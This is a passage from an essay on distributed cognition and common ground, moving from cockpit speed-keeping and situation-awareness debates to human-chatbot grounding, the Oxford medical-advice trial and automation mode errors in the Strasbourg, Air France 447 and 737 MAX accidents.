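Roth, Mavin and Munro argue in *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* (2015) that accounts of joint cognitive systems leave out pilots' practised movements. Using simulator sessions in which pilots thought aloud and recordings that pilots later discussed, they found that much of flying consists of sequences of these movements, which they call kinetic melodies. When pilots fly more than one type of aircraft, a sequence that belongs in one cockpit may start in another where it doesn't fit. This weakens Hutchins's claim that a cockpit is easy to observe, since a habit may stay invisible until it causes an error. The theory can still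 count the habit as part of the system, but an inventory of the displays and procedures would be incomplete without it.

### A team that makes sense of radio signals

Attfield and colleagues extend distributed cognition to sensemaking, using an exercise in which an analyst identified enemy units. The analyst had no card of answers like the one pilots use for landing speeds, which were worked out years ago.

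The analyst was part of an intelligence cell tracking a simulated beach landing. Radio operators intercepted messages and passed on their content and the direction they came from. A direction finder combined several bearings to fix each location, chose extracts from the messages, and sent reports to the analyst. The analyst worked out who was speaking and sent summaries to a supervisor, and priorities for what to listen for next went back to the radio operators. Interpretation was the analyst's job, but the direction finder had already interpreted the signals and decided which extracts he would see.

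Attfield and colleagues divide the resources for this work into three kinds: knowledge and beliefs about how things are, values and goals about how somebody wants them to be, and actions that somebody can take to address the difference. Any of these may be in a head, on paper or on a screen. The printed table of radios holds knowledge that other people collected long before the exercise. When the analyst strikes out a row, he records a belief about this particular enemy and marks what he has checked. If a message arrives on a frequency that matches no row, he can see that something is wrong, so questioning the frame takes little more than a glance, as with the needle and the marker.

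They go further with crime-scene examiners, who typically walk the scene first and fill in a standard report afterwards. They argue that "the report is the frame", rather than just an aid to the examiner's thinking, and that writing in the blanks elaborates that frame. This seems too strong, since someone could fill in every box without producing an account that makes sense to anyone. It is safer to say that the form holds part of the frame.

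The crime-scene case also suggests when it may be better to share less. Examiners should choose what to collect without a theory of who did it, so that they don't bias the people who interpret the evidence later. The signals cell does the opposite, using its current picture to decide what the radio operators listen for. That saves effort if the picture is right, but if it is wrong, the operators could miss the messages that would correct it.

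### Whose situation awareness?

Endsley's three levels of situation awareness describe what one person perceives, understands and expects. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues apply them to a system of people and their tools in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (2006). In their example, a firefighter carries a gas analyser into a building. The analyser registers the level of a toxic gas, compares it with a threshold and shows that the level could be hazardous. The firefighter reads the display and realises that he needs to get out. The incident commander sees him pause in the doorway, decides that the crew is in danger, and switches to a defensive response.

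Each of the three holds different information, and the commander never learns the reading. Stanton and colleagues conclude that team members need compatible awareness more than identical awareness, because they have different jobs. They define distributed situation awareness as the knowledge that is active in a system for a particular task. They also count devices as having some awareness, at least in the sense that devices hold relevant information, but they don't dismiss the awareness of individuals.

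Salmon, Walker and Stanton, in *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), go further and argue that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. Their main case is a 2007 collision near Kerang, Australia, in which a truck drove into the path of a passenger train and 11 passengers died. Official investigators found no causal fault in the train, truck, road or warning lights, and said that for reasons they couldn't determine, the driver had failed to respond in time. Prosecutors charged him, but a jury acquitted him.

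According to Salmon and colleagues, the driver had taken the route every week for seven years without meeting a train, and he checked the lights but did not perceive them as flashing. Features of the site obscured the train. Information about earlier near misses had not travelled through the system, and a risk assessment had not raised enough concern to bring forward the installation of barriers. An investigator who looked no further than the driver's inattention would have missed these factors.

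In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley argues that many criticisms of her model rest on misunderstandings. She objects that the distributed view seems to treat awareness as sufficient as long as someone or something in the system has it. Kerang shows why that wouldn't be enough, since knowledge of the near misses did exist somewhere. Salmon and colleagues can answer that they study whether information gets to where it is needed. That is a good answer, but it means that individual awareness still matters, because the information has to reach someone who can use it.

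The slogan that only systems lose awareness is therefore too strong. The driver did not know that a train was coming, and this was a fact about him, even if the reasons for it lay elsewhere. Salmon and colleagues were replying to Dekker, who had criticised accident explanations for circular reasoning in which people lost awareness because they were complacent, and were known to be complacent because they had lost awareness. Salmon and colleagues say instead that the system lost awareness because awareness is an "emergent property", one that arises only from the parts interacting. This explains no more than the circular reasoning did. Their list of what went wrong at Kerang is much more informative.

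The two camps have since moved closer. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2017), in *State-Of-Science*, conclude that no single approach suits every problem, and that researchers should choose an individual, team or system model accordingly. A designer of a pilot's display may need Endsley's model, while an investigator studying why a warning never reached the pilot needs to look at the system. Salmon and Plant, in *Distributed situation awareness*, later extended the distributed model to whole societies, partly because of advances in AI. The objection about knowledge being "somewhere" is harder to answer at that scale.

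### Replacing the card with a model

Suppose an airline replaces the booklet with a machine-learning model that takes in the weight, wind, runway and other factors, and displays four recommended speeds. This could be an improvement, since the model could allow for conditions that the card ignores, and the speeds could go straight to the dials without anyone copying them. But some of the properties that made the cockpit's memory reliable would be easier to preserve than others.

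The pilots can still have shared access if the airline puts the recommendation where both can see it. Shared access is weaker if each pilot has a separate tablet, and weaker still if one asks a chatbot and passes on the answer, because the other doesn't know what was asked.

Redundancy can easily give false reassurance, because two screens that repeat one calculation will agree even if it is wrong. Two dials that pilots set from the wrong card will also agree, but the pilots can check the card against a separate weight display. An airline that wants such a check on the model has to build one in. Crews on many aircraft already do take-off calculations by computer, and a NASA case study shows how a check can work. The crew enters the take-off weight into an electronic flight bag, which calculates the speeds, and the weight without fuel into the flight management system, which calculates its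 own, less refined speeds for comparison. But if both entries come from the same faulty loading figures, the results may still agree.

*Take-off performance calculation and entry errors*, a review by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, documents 31 accidents and incidents from 1989 to mid-2009 that involved wrong take-off weights or speeds. The errors had many different origins. In one case summarised by the Flight Safety Foundation, a dispatcher gave the weight as 120,000 kg instead of 210,183 kg, and the crew raised the plane's nose at 125 knots instead of 140, but recovered. SKYbrary's *FMS Data Input Errors* adds that the same weight can appear under different names and in different units, and that some systems accept missing speeds without alerting the crew. After investigating a serious incident, the Dutch Safety Board recommended that the manufacturer Embraer start developing an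 independent onboard system to detect gross input errors.

A model that calculates the speeds is harder to inspect than the card. Anyone who looks at the card can see which weight the crew chose and which speeds go with it, and can turn the page to see how much another 2,000 lb would change them. The model's screen should also show the weight, because that would expose the most basic mistakes, and it could let pilots try other values. But a pilot who sees all the inputs still can't see how the model turned them into a speed. If the model also writes an explanation, the crew has to check that too, and it may not describe how the model arrived at its answer.

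The model may also change over time. The card gives the same speeds for the same weight throughout the life of the aircraft, so pilots can gradually learn what is normal. That sense was the last defence when every copy showed the same wrong value. Pilots would find it harder to acquire if the recommendation depended on dozens of variables, or if engineers retrained the model every few months. This argument is based on the cockpit, but it seems to apply equally to a nurse who receives sepsis alerts.

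### Does the system think, and who answers for it?

Hutchins calls the process memory because the crew creates representations inside the cockpit system, which keeps them and uses them to organise what happens later. Many readers will object that only the pilots literally remember, but his definition doesn't require the cockpit to have experiences. He also doesn't claim that the card remembers by itself, just as a neuroscientist wouldn't claim that a single brain cell does.

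A critic can accept this description and still object to the word "thinking". The choice of word seems to matter little in the landing example, where one can explain everything important about the markers without settling what a mind is. Words like "aware" and "understand" are riskier, because they can make a warning on a screen that nobody reads look like knowledge. Hutchins's definition offers some protection against this mistake. It requires the system to use the stored information, so an unread warning would not count as remembering.

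The other objection is that if the whole system thinks, nobody in particular is responsible. Salmon and colleagues come close to inviting this objection when they rewrite an imaginary cross-examination of a doctor whose patient died after receiving a combination of drugs that had harmed her eighteen years earlier in another state. The doctor says that the information was somewhere in the system but never reached him. Counsel then calls the next fourteen witnesses, including the designer, the chief executive and the nurses, together as "the system". Salmon and colleagues like this outcome because the jury can learn how to prevent another death, but the patient's family might reasonably want to know who should have passed the information on.

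Distributed cognition still leaves room to ask who is responsible for a mistake. To describe how a crew and its instruments keep track of speeds, Hutchins has to specify who selects the card, who reads out the speeds and who checks which dial, which makes it easier to identify a person who skipped a step. Formal responsibility can also stay with one person while the work is shared. On the three-person crews that Hazlehurst studied, the captain remains in command and answers for the first officer's performance even when the first officer is flying. But the theory can't determine how much blame each person deserves. A hospital that adopts an AI system still has to decide who must check its inputs, who may overrule it, and who answers for the result if each assumed the other had looked.

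## Common ground: whether a person and an AI system share an interpretation

Two people can look at the same screen, reach different conclusions, and not notice for some time. Pilots guard against this by reading their landing speeds aloud and repeating them. This builds common ground, which is what the parties to a joint task know and know that they share. The second part is easy to overlook. Suppose a nurse and a doctor have each seen a patient's dialysis catheter, but neither knows that the other has. When the doctor orders fluids, the nurse can't tell whether he allowed for the catheter or missed it.

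### How people repair a misunderstanding

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use "grounding" to mean the process by which people add to their common ground. The speaker and listener try to reach the point where both believe the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Understanding is never perfect, and how much is enough depends on what they are doing. Friends gossiping can let a half-heard name go, but someone writing down a telephone number needs to get every digit right.

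Clark and Brennan divide a contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something, and in the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, but stumbles over the last word. "Have a car?" says Barbara. "Yeah," says Alan, and she answers, "No." Although Alan spoke the whole question at the start, Clark and Brennan argue that he hadn't asked it until Barbara understood. Her "No" is good evidence that she did, because it answers the question he meant.

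Barbara knew that she had missed something, but a listener who mishears without realising it won't ask for a repetition. People therefore also look for positive signs of understanding. In another recording, a man gives his address as 49 Skipton Place. The listener repeats the number as "forty-one", the man says "nine", and the listener corrects it to forty-nine. If the listener had just said "okay", the mistake would have gone unnoticed. A reply can expose a misunderstanding in the same way. When Groucho Marx tells Chico that he wants him to meet Mr. Jones, Chico asks where, which shows that he hasn't understood the remark as an introduction.

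All this takes effort, and Clark and Brennan think people try to keep the partners' total effort low. Saying something rough and letting the listener help is often easier than composing a perfect sentence. The balance depends on the medium. A listener can nod or look puzzled in the middle of a sentence when face to face, but not over email. Each change of speaker also takes more work in email, so people tend to put more into each message.

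A chat window falls somewhere in between. Replies come quickly and the user can reread them, but the system usually receives nothing from her until she presses send, so it can't detect that she frowned or stopped reading partway through. The effort is also uneven, because the software can produce a page of text in seconds and the user then has to read it.

### Four requirements for working together

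Conversation is one kind of joint activity, in which people coordinate an extended series of actions. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, list four requirements for such activity. The participants must agree to work together, be able to predict one another, be able to redirect one another, and maintain their common ground. Writing long before today's language models, they thought no existing or foreseeable automation could fully meet the first requirement. Current conversational systems meet some of these requirements much better than others.

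The agreement, which they call the Basic Compact, is usually unspoken. People who enter it accept some shared goals, repair misunderstandings when they find them, and tell the others before they drop out. Developers train chatbots to respond helpfully, and in ordinary conversation the chatbots act much as if they were keeping such an agreement. For example, they usually offer a correction when the user points out a mistake. The duty to give notice is harder to meet. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so some products cut or condense the early part of a conversation that exceeds the limit. A user who doesn't know this will carry on as though the system still had every detail she gave it earlier.

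Mutual predictability is weaker. An AI system may give different answers to two questions that mean the same thing to the person asking. Klein, Woods and colleagues noted that making a system more adaptable can make it less predictable, and that people often predict their teammates by asking what they themselves would think, which doesn't usually work with machines. The model's ability to predict the user is also limited, because it has only what the user typed and any records the software supplies. A worry the user hasn't put into words can't affect the answer.

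Conversational systems do best at being redirected. The user can stop an answer, narrow the question or ask for a different approach, all in ordinary language. But Klein, Woods and colleagues also wanted people to be able to set policies, meaning limits on what a system may do that hold even if the component they govern doesn't cooperate. Denying an agent access to the payment tool is such a limit, because the agent then can't pay anyone, whatever the model generates. A written instruction to a chatbot doesn't qualify, since it works only if the model follows it.

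Maintaining common ground is the hardest requirement to meet. Klein, Woods and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a display that the whole staff shared. The brigade commander couldn't see whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to make sure. A conversational system can produce a similar question, such as whether the user has seen a warning, but at present it is usually the user who has to recognise that the question is needed.

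Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, analysed 16 interviews with designers, developers and other practitioners who work on systems built with language models. They distinguish three ways of working with AI. In one-shot assistance, the user asks for something and fixes the result afterwards. In weak collaboration, the user and the system go back and forth, but the user has to work out what went wrong and steer the system back. In grounded collaboration, the system helps make assumptions explicit, so repair no longer depends entirely on the user. They also cite a benchmark study by Poelitz and colleagues (2026), which found that current systems often give overly long answers, do little grounding, and leave most of the alignment work to people.

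To deal with misunderstandings, the practitioners split work into small stages, asked the system to restate its assumptions or summarise where the task stood, and set up ways to revise or undo what it had done. Asking for a restatement is sensible, although a model that restates an assumption correctly may still depart from it later. The interviews cover only what practitioners noticed and tried, so we can't tell from them how often a restatement catches a misunderstanding, or how many misunderstandings nobody caught.

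### When the system supplies the interpretation

A search engine returns documents for the reader to interpret, while a language model can return an interpretation as well. Suppose a doctor is beginning to doubt that a patient with a fever and a dry cough has pneumonia. On the third day, the doctor asks a chatbot to summarise the notes and gets a clear paragraph about an older woman with pneumonia who is responding slowly to antibiotics. The notes support everything in the summary, but it omits her raised eosinophil count, which is not obviously explained by pneumonia, and treats the diagnosis as settled.

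Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, worry about AI systems presenting a finished interpretation while a person's understanding is still vague. Their position paper has no data of its own and relies partly on earlier research on human teams, which found that people who saw someone else's insight too early risked focusing on it without properly checking its quality. In their example of a criminal investigation, an AI system links clues by filling gaps in the evidence with assumptions, then presents the chain in a diagram with a confident explanation. They also acknowledge the advantage of letting people type in scattered thoughts as they are, without first fitting them into a table or form.

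It seems right that people always start from an early frame, and that one from a chatbot is no worse in itself than one from a colleague. The problem lies more in how the chatbot presents it. A colleague's hunch usually sounds like a hunch, and one can ask what prompted it, whereas a chatbot's summary comes as finished prose, often with a single reading and no sign of what it left out. A list of three rival explanations might keep the doctor's mind open, but Cheng and Houben's paper doesn't test either kind of output.

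*What Do You Mean?* (Habibi, Ha and colleagues, 2025) reports two small studies, with 20 and 16 participants. In one, participants had to suggest a good activity for a friend's last day in San Francisco. A scripted agent first led them to accept that "good" meant "thrilling", and then asked for their own definition. It then told them that the friend was a keen amateur baker and that a local bakery offered a sourdough class, which was not thrilling. The other study used a language model and allowed freer conversation. Across the two studies, participants shifted their definitions in response to the agent's suggestions, especially after it introduced a social situation, but they also brought in their own values.

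This shows that people's interpretations change during such conversations, but not that they change for the worse. Someone who learns that her friend loves baking has a good reason to change her mind about what he would enjoy. The researchers also designed the script to create a conflict, and the question had no correct answer. Testing Cheng and Houben's worry would require a task with a known answer, in which some people see the AI system's interpretation before forming their own and others see it after.

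The difficulty grows when several people work together. *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work* (Guan and Rieh, 2026), another position paper without data, argues that colleagues normally trust one another's judgement because they know who did the work and how skilled that person is. If a colleague used AI, the others can't easily tell whether it helped with her analysis or replaced it. They may then spend time checking work they would once have trusted, or accept it without the debate it needed. For example, someone who writes a literature review by hand has to group the papers, compare their methods and change her mind as she reads. If she starts from a generated synthesis, she mostly has to decide whether it looks plausible, and her colleagues can't see which papers the system left out or how it handled papers that disagreed.

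Suppose the doctor now discusses her patient with a specialist who has read the same generated summary, and they agree on pneumonia. Their agreement may not amount to a second opinion, because an error in the summary could have misled them both, just as two dials will match if the pilots set them from the same wrong card. Each thinks they are hearing the other's own reading of the case, but both started from a summary that neither of them wrote.

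Guan and Rieh propose a shared workspace in which software records where each contribution came from and keeps competing interpretations separate until people have compared them. They illustrate it with a financial analyst who thinks that a widening gap between corporate and government borrowing costs predicts a fall in share prices. Her AI assistant points out that she hasn't accounted for times when the gap widened but shares didn't fall, so she refines the hypothesis. When she submits it, the software records her authorship and her chain of evidence. This would help her colleagues, but to know whose idea they are discussing, they would also need the record to show that part of the reasoning started with the assistant.

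### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much understanding is lost between a person and a model. In this preregistered randomised trial, 1,298 people in the UK assessed medical scenarios. The results appeared first as a preprint in 2025 and later in *Nature Medicine*.

Doctors helped write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed in the brain. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out with friends, and another about a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to an emergency department. Some used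 a language model, while a control group used whatever they would normally rely on, such as an online search or their own judgement.

The researchers also tested the models without any participants. The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*. With people in the conversation, that advantage disappeared. Participants who used a model made no better decisions than the control group. (The researchers' own summary goes further, and says that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement.)

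The University of Oxford describes three places where the exchange went wrong, and each corresponds to something that Clark and Brennan or Klein, Woods and colleagues would look for. In one, participants often didn't know which details the model needed. A participant who typed only that the young man had a bad headache after a night out would have left out the most important detail, which is how quickly it started. A severe headache that comes on within seconds can be a sign of bleeding in the brain, while one that builds up overnight after drinking is much more likely to be a hangover. A doctor would ask about this, and somebody has to, because a person with no medical training doesn't know that it matters.

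The models were also unpredictable, giving very different answers to slightly different questions. Two participants with the same scenario could get different advice because they had phrased the question differently, and neither would have had reason to suspect it. Finally, the answers often mixed good and bad recommendations, and participants struggled to tell them apart, so the right answer could be on the screen and still not become common ground. Grounding can't help much with this, because a participant can understand a piece of advice and still not know whether it is good.

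The participants were reading about an illness they didn't have. A real patient can notice a new symptom or remember something halfway through the conversation, but may also be frightened or in pain, so it's hard to say whether real use would go better or worse. The control group was needed to show whether the model helped people at all. Although the model was nearly always right, the trial found no benefit in the quality of people's decisions.

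All three models date from 2024, and later ones are much stronger. On naming the conditions, though, greater medical knowledge could have added only about five percentage points to what these models achieved alone. Most of the possible improvement was in the conversation. A newer model might do better there if it asked about the missing detail before giving an answer, and a trial with new users could find out. Another exam for the model alone could not, and for this reason Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, wants developers to test such systems with real users, much as drug companies run clinical trials. (Physicians who use language models are a different case, since they know which details a diagnosis depends on.)

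### Teammate or tool

It is natural to describe a person and an AI system as a team when they converse in ordinary language. Some researchers were aiming for such teams well before chatbots became common. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, write of machines that will function "less like tools and more like teammates". A National Academies text adopts mutual predictability, common ground and the ability to redirect one another as requirements for teams of people and automation. *Quenching Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance* turns common ground into advice for design teams, and describes teammates as people and machines that offer help and information before being asked.

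The best argument for the word is that it makes designers think about coordination. Someone who designs a tool may try to make it unobtrusive. Klein, Woods and colleagues reject that goal for automation, because a system that quietly compensates for a problem can leave its operators unaware of the trouble until the system is close to its limits. They want people to have a model of the machine as a participant in the work. "Tool" also fits a language model badly in one respect. Using a hammer doesn't require common ground, but a doctor who asks a language model to summarize her patient's notes needs to know how it interpreted her request.

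However, the word may lead people to expect things the system doesn't do. If a human colleague has read the notes and doesn't mention a drug allergy, a doctor can reasonably take that as a sign that there isn't one, but she can't safely conclude the same from a chatbot's silence. Klein, Woods and colleagues themselves cite an argument by Charles Billings and Woods that people are so much better at coordinating than machines that the difference will always cause problems for such teams. Cheng and Houben add that people tend to treat computers as social actors, which makes a system's suggestions more persuasive.

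In 2004 Klein, Woods and colleagues guessed that machines might eventually be team members in the way a young child or a novice can be: literal-minded about language, poor at anticipating what others need, and insensitive to nuance. Language models have since made the prediction about language outdated. The comparison is now less helpful because a chatbot can misunderstand a question and still answer like an expert, whereas a novice who doesn't understand usually sounds like a novice, so her colleagues know to check.

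Many designers seem to want machines to be both supportive tools and team players, as Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) do in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*. They drew up 14 rules of thumb from a review of 120 articles and revised them after feedback from eight practitioners and then from another 13. One rule is that displays should put data in context. For example, some marathon runners have a resting heart rate below the alarm threshold in many hospitals, and a nurse who can see a runner's normal rate will know that the alarm means little. Other rules are that technology should be no more assertive than necessary and should defer to people. The practitioners judged whether the rules made sense and how well existing products followed them, but these judgments don't show that people work better with products that follow the rules.

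Much of the disagreement goes away if "teammate" is a goal for designers and not a description for users. Designers can work through the four requirements without using the word, but users who hear it may reasonably conclude that the system already meets them, and current systems meet them unevenly. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest judging a collaboration by who has to repair misunderstandings, which one could check by counting in transcripts who noticed each one and who corrected it. To test whether the label itself changes how carefully people check, an experiment could give two groups the same system and tell only one of them that it is a teammate.

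## Losing track of the automation: evidence from the cockpit

A pilot can misread an autopilot as easily as a user can misread a chatbot. Modern airliners offer several ways to do the same thing. To descend, for example, a pilot might set a rate of descent, an angle of descent or a target altitude. Each of these is a mode, a rule for what the autopilot does with the number it receives. Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008) said that a typical transport aircraft has about 25 modes for thrust, direction and height. They found that some pilots wrongly assumed that every vertical navigation mode took its target altitudes from the flight plan.

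### Modes, surprises and the loop

A mode error happens when someone does the right thing for one mode while the machine is in another, like typing a password with caps lock on. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, point out that mode errors require both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine in which the same action can have different effects. With a word processor, nothing goes wrong until the user presses a key. Cockpit systems can also change mode by themselves, for example on reaching a target altitude, so problems can arise even when the pilot does nothing.

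An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something the crew didn't expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Sarter and Woods give the example of an A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990. On their account, the pilot selected a lower altitude without realising that the plane was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. Because it was that close, the selection also switched the autopilot to open descent mode, which the crew didn't discover until ten seconds before impact. In this mode, the engines idle and the system ignores altitude limits programmed earlier.

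The out-of-the-loop performance problem is that people who have been watching automation are worse at noticing a failure and taking over than people who have been doing the task themselves. "Out of the loop" here refers to what a person knows, and she may still have full authority to step in. Endsley and Kiris (1995) demonstrated the problem with a navigation task in which a computer made some or all of the decisions. When the computer failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports a later experiment in which people did better while a computer carried out their decisions, but recovered less well when it failed than people who had carried out their own.

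### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots each fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training. An instructor played both the other pilot and air traffic control, and the pilots answered questions during the flight.

| Task | Result |
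| --- | --- |
| Routine work, such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern | Fewer than 6 of 20 had any difficulty |
| Abort a take-off at 40 knots | 4 of 20 disconnected the automatic throttle without prompting |
| Leave the automatic approach mode | 3 of 20 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |
| Say when the go-around mode becomes available | 5 of 20 knew |

The take-off question shows how serious a mode error could be. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle is still pushing the levers towards take-off power. If a pilot pulls them back and lets go, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots described pulling the levers back, using reverse thrust and braking, but didn't mention disconnecting the automatic throttle. Some argued afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who didn't expect the levers to move would think to do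 this.

During the approach, the experimenters also cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides a plane down to the runway, and its indicator disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the place where it had been. A fact missing from a chatbot's summary is just as easy to overlook.

Experience helped with some of this. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on a mode that would act on a new target they had entered, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But experience did not reliably make pilots aware of the gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards.

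The researchers chose rare situations to expose such gaps, and the pilots had no real colleague to help them, so we can't tell from the results how often crews lose track of the automation on ordinary flights. But the results do show that a pilot can handle the automation well every day without understanding what it would do in a rare situation.

### Strasbourg, 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 from Lyon flew into a wooded mountain about ten nautical miles short of the runway at Strasbourg. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. The main source is the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

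The crew had planned an approach in which radio beams guide the aircraft sideways and downwards. The controller cleared them for a different one, in which the pilots manage the descent themselves by comparing their height with their distance from a beacon. The captain refused at first, then agreed when he heard that his own plan might mean waiting for three departures. The controller gave him headings to shorten the route. The captain turned in too tightly, and the co-pilot told him so twice. They were still correcting the turn when they reached the point where the descent should begin.

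The captain had calculated that the slope on the chart was 3.3 degrees. A320 pilots used the same knob and display window to set either an angle or a vertical speed, and a separate button to switch between the two. The window showed "3.3" for 3.3 degrees in angle mode and "33" for 3,300 feet a minute in vertical-speed mode. At the speed they were flying, a 3.3-degree descent would have been roughly 1,000 feet a minute, but they descended at 3,300.

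The investigators were left with three possible explanations. The captain may have forgotten to change mode, or pressed an identical button near the knob instead. He may have meant to use vertical speed and dialled the number from his briefing out of habit. Or he may have done everything correctly and a faulty control panel passed on the wrong value. The investigators had confirmed three such faults on another aircraft but considered such a fault very unlikely here. Confusion between the two modes is therefore the likely cause, although the FAA's *Airbus A320-111* summary notes that nobody conclusively established it.

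All three explanations leave the same puzzle, which is why neither pilot noticed.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 58 | The descent begins |
| 44 | The descent rate passes 1,000 feet a minute, about the limit for a normal approach |
| About 40 | The vertical-speed indicator turns amber, and stays amber |
| 28 | The captain sees that the airspeed is too high and extends the airbrakes |
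| 18 | The plane passes a point where the crew should check their height, about 550 feet too low; there is no sign of a check |
| 16 | The captain says they must watch that it doesn't descend; the co-pilot is talking about the sideways track |
| 1 | An automatic voice calls "two hundred" |

Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the plane's increasing speed gave the captain a good clue that it was diving. He treated the speed as something to correct, without asking what had caused it. In terms of data/frame theory, the speed was an anomaly, but he never questioned his frame, which was that the autopilot was flying a normal descent.

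The captain was wary of the A320 and had put off moving to it for as long as he could. The month before, another A320 he was flying had descended at 5,000 feet a minute, and neither the airline nor the manufacturer could explain why. On an earlier flight that day, he had invited a fellow captain into the cockpit to talk about it. The investigators thought he distrusted the aircraft in general, and his own ability to manage it, but had almost total confidence in its basic autopilot modes because they resembled the ones he knew. Asking someone how much they trust "the system" would not reveal this difference between trust in the aircraft and trust in particular modes.

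Both pilots were also new to the aircraft, with 162 and 61 hours on it. The investigators cited an estimate that pilots need about 800 hours on a computerised aircraft to form a clear idea of what they do and don't know about it.

The design gave them little help. The digits in the window were three times as large as the label showing the mode. A white box marked each mode change on the main display for ten seconds, but a pilot had to look almost directly at it to read it. Airbus expected crews to check every selection on that display, but it didn't show the selected vertical speed or angle. The investigators could not demonstrate, however, that the layout caused the accident.

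An experiment makes it harder to blame this crew alone. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 2007), the experimenter secretly put a simulated aircraft into vertical-speed mode during an approach, producing a steep descent. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the change before the plane was significantly off its path. Interruptions probably make detection less likely. In a survey of 276 pilots at a US airline (published by the Flight Safety Foundation, 2010), 38% said that after an interruption they deliberately checked the automation mode less than half the time.

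At least two very similar incidents had already happened in other countries, but neither Airbus nor the certification authorities knew about them. One airline had forbidden its crews to use the angle mode because it didn't want to pay for the extra training. As with the near misses at Kerang, the knowledge hadn't reached the people who could have acted on it. In the autopilot's window, only a small dot had distinguished 3.3 from 33. Airbus later changed the display so that vertical speeds appear with four digits. Hutchins and Donald Norman had meanwhile designed a replacement for the autopilot's whole control panel, following the principle described in UCSD's *Distributed Cognition in Aviation* that important differences in meaning should be easy to see.

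### Air France 447

The crew of Air France 447 lost track of what was happening and couldn't work it out again, whereas the Strasbourg crew had a mistaken account of their situation. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. The speed readings stopped agreeing, and the autopilot disconnected. Four minutes and 23 seconds later the plane hit the Atlantic, and all 228 people on board died.

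The BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) attributes the accident partly to the crew's failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the relevant procedure and to diagnose the stall that followed. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle to give enough lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the pilot flying mostly held it up.

| | What he had to go on | What he seems to have believed |
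| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot flying, right seat | Failed speed readings, a sudden handover, stall warnings, shaking and noise, guidance bars that sometimes pointed up | First that he had to hold or regain height; later, perhaps, that they were flying too fast |
| Pilot not flying, left seat | Failed speed readings, altimeters showing a climb, system messages | First that they were climbing and should go down; later, no settled account |
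| Captain, back after about a minute and a half | A plane falling fast with its nose up, a warning that came and went, two colleagues who said they didn't understand | No settled account until very late |

The third column is partly guesswork, because the pilots said little about what they thought was happening. They had their first chance to agree on it within half a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, when the pilot not flying said that they had lost the airspeed readings and told his colleague to go back down. His colleague agreed and reduced the climb, but didn't stop it. By the time the stall warning began to sound continuously, 46 seconds after the disconnection, at least one airspeed display was working again. Neither pilot mentioned the warning. They had just seen other instruments fail, so they had some reason to doubt this one, and a stall warning will make no sense to a pilot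 who thinks he is flying too fast.

Then the stall warning became misleading. It depended on angle-of-attack readings, which the software treated as invalid below 60 knots, so it stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed picked up and the warning came back. He could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was the mistake. The A330 had no display that showed the angle of attack directly, so nobody could check.

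The captain walked in at about the time the warning stopped, so he hadn't seen the climb that explained what followed. He also couldn't easily see what the pilot flying was doing with his sidestick, and the A330's two sidesticks don't move together. The others most needed to know that the pilot flying had been holding the nose up for some time, but he didn't say so until less than a minute before impact, when it was too late. The captain then told him not to climb.

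Normally, the A330's computers prevent a stall, however hard the pilot pulls back on the sidestick. When the airspeed readings disagreed, the computers also switched to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. The pilot not flying read out the change. It is unknown whether his colleague understood what it meant, but a habit of relying on the protection would help explain why he kept pulling back.

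### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents were flying by hand. Lion Air 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose when a sensor showed too steep an angle of attack. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave a false reading, so the software repeatedly lowered the nose.

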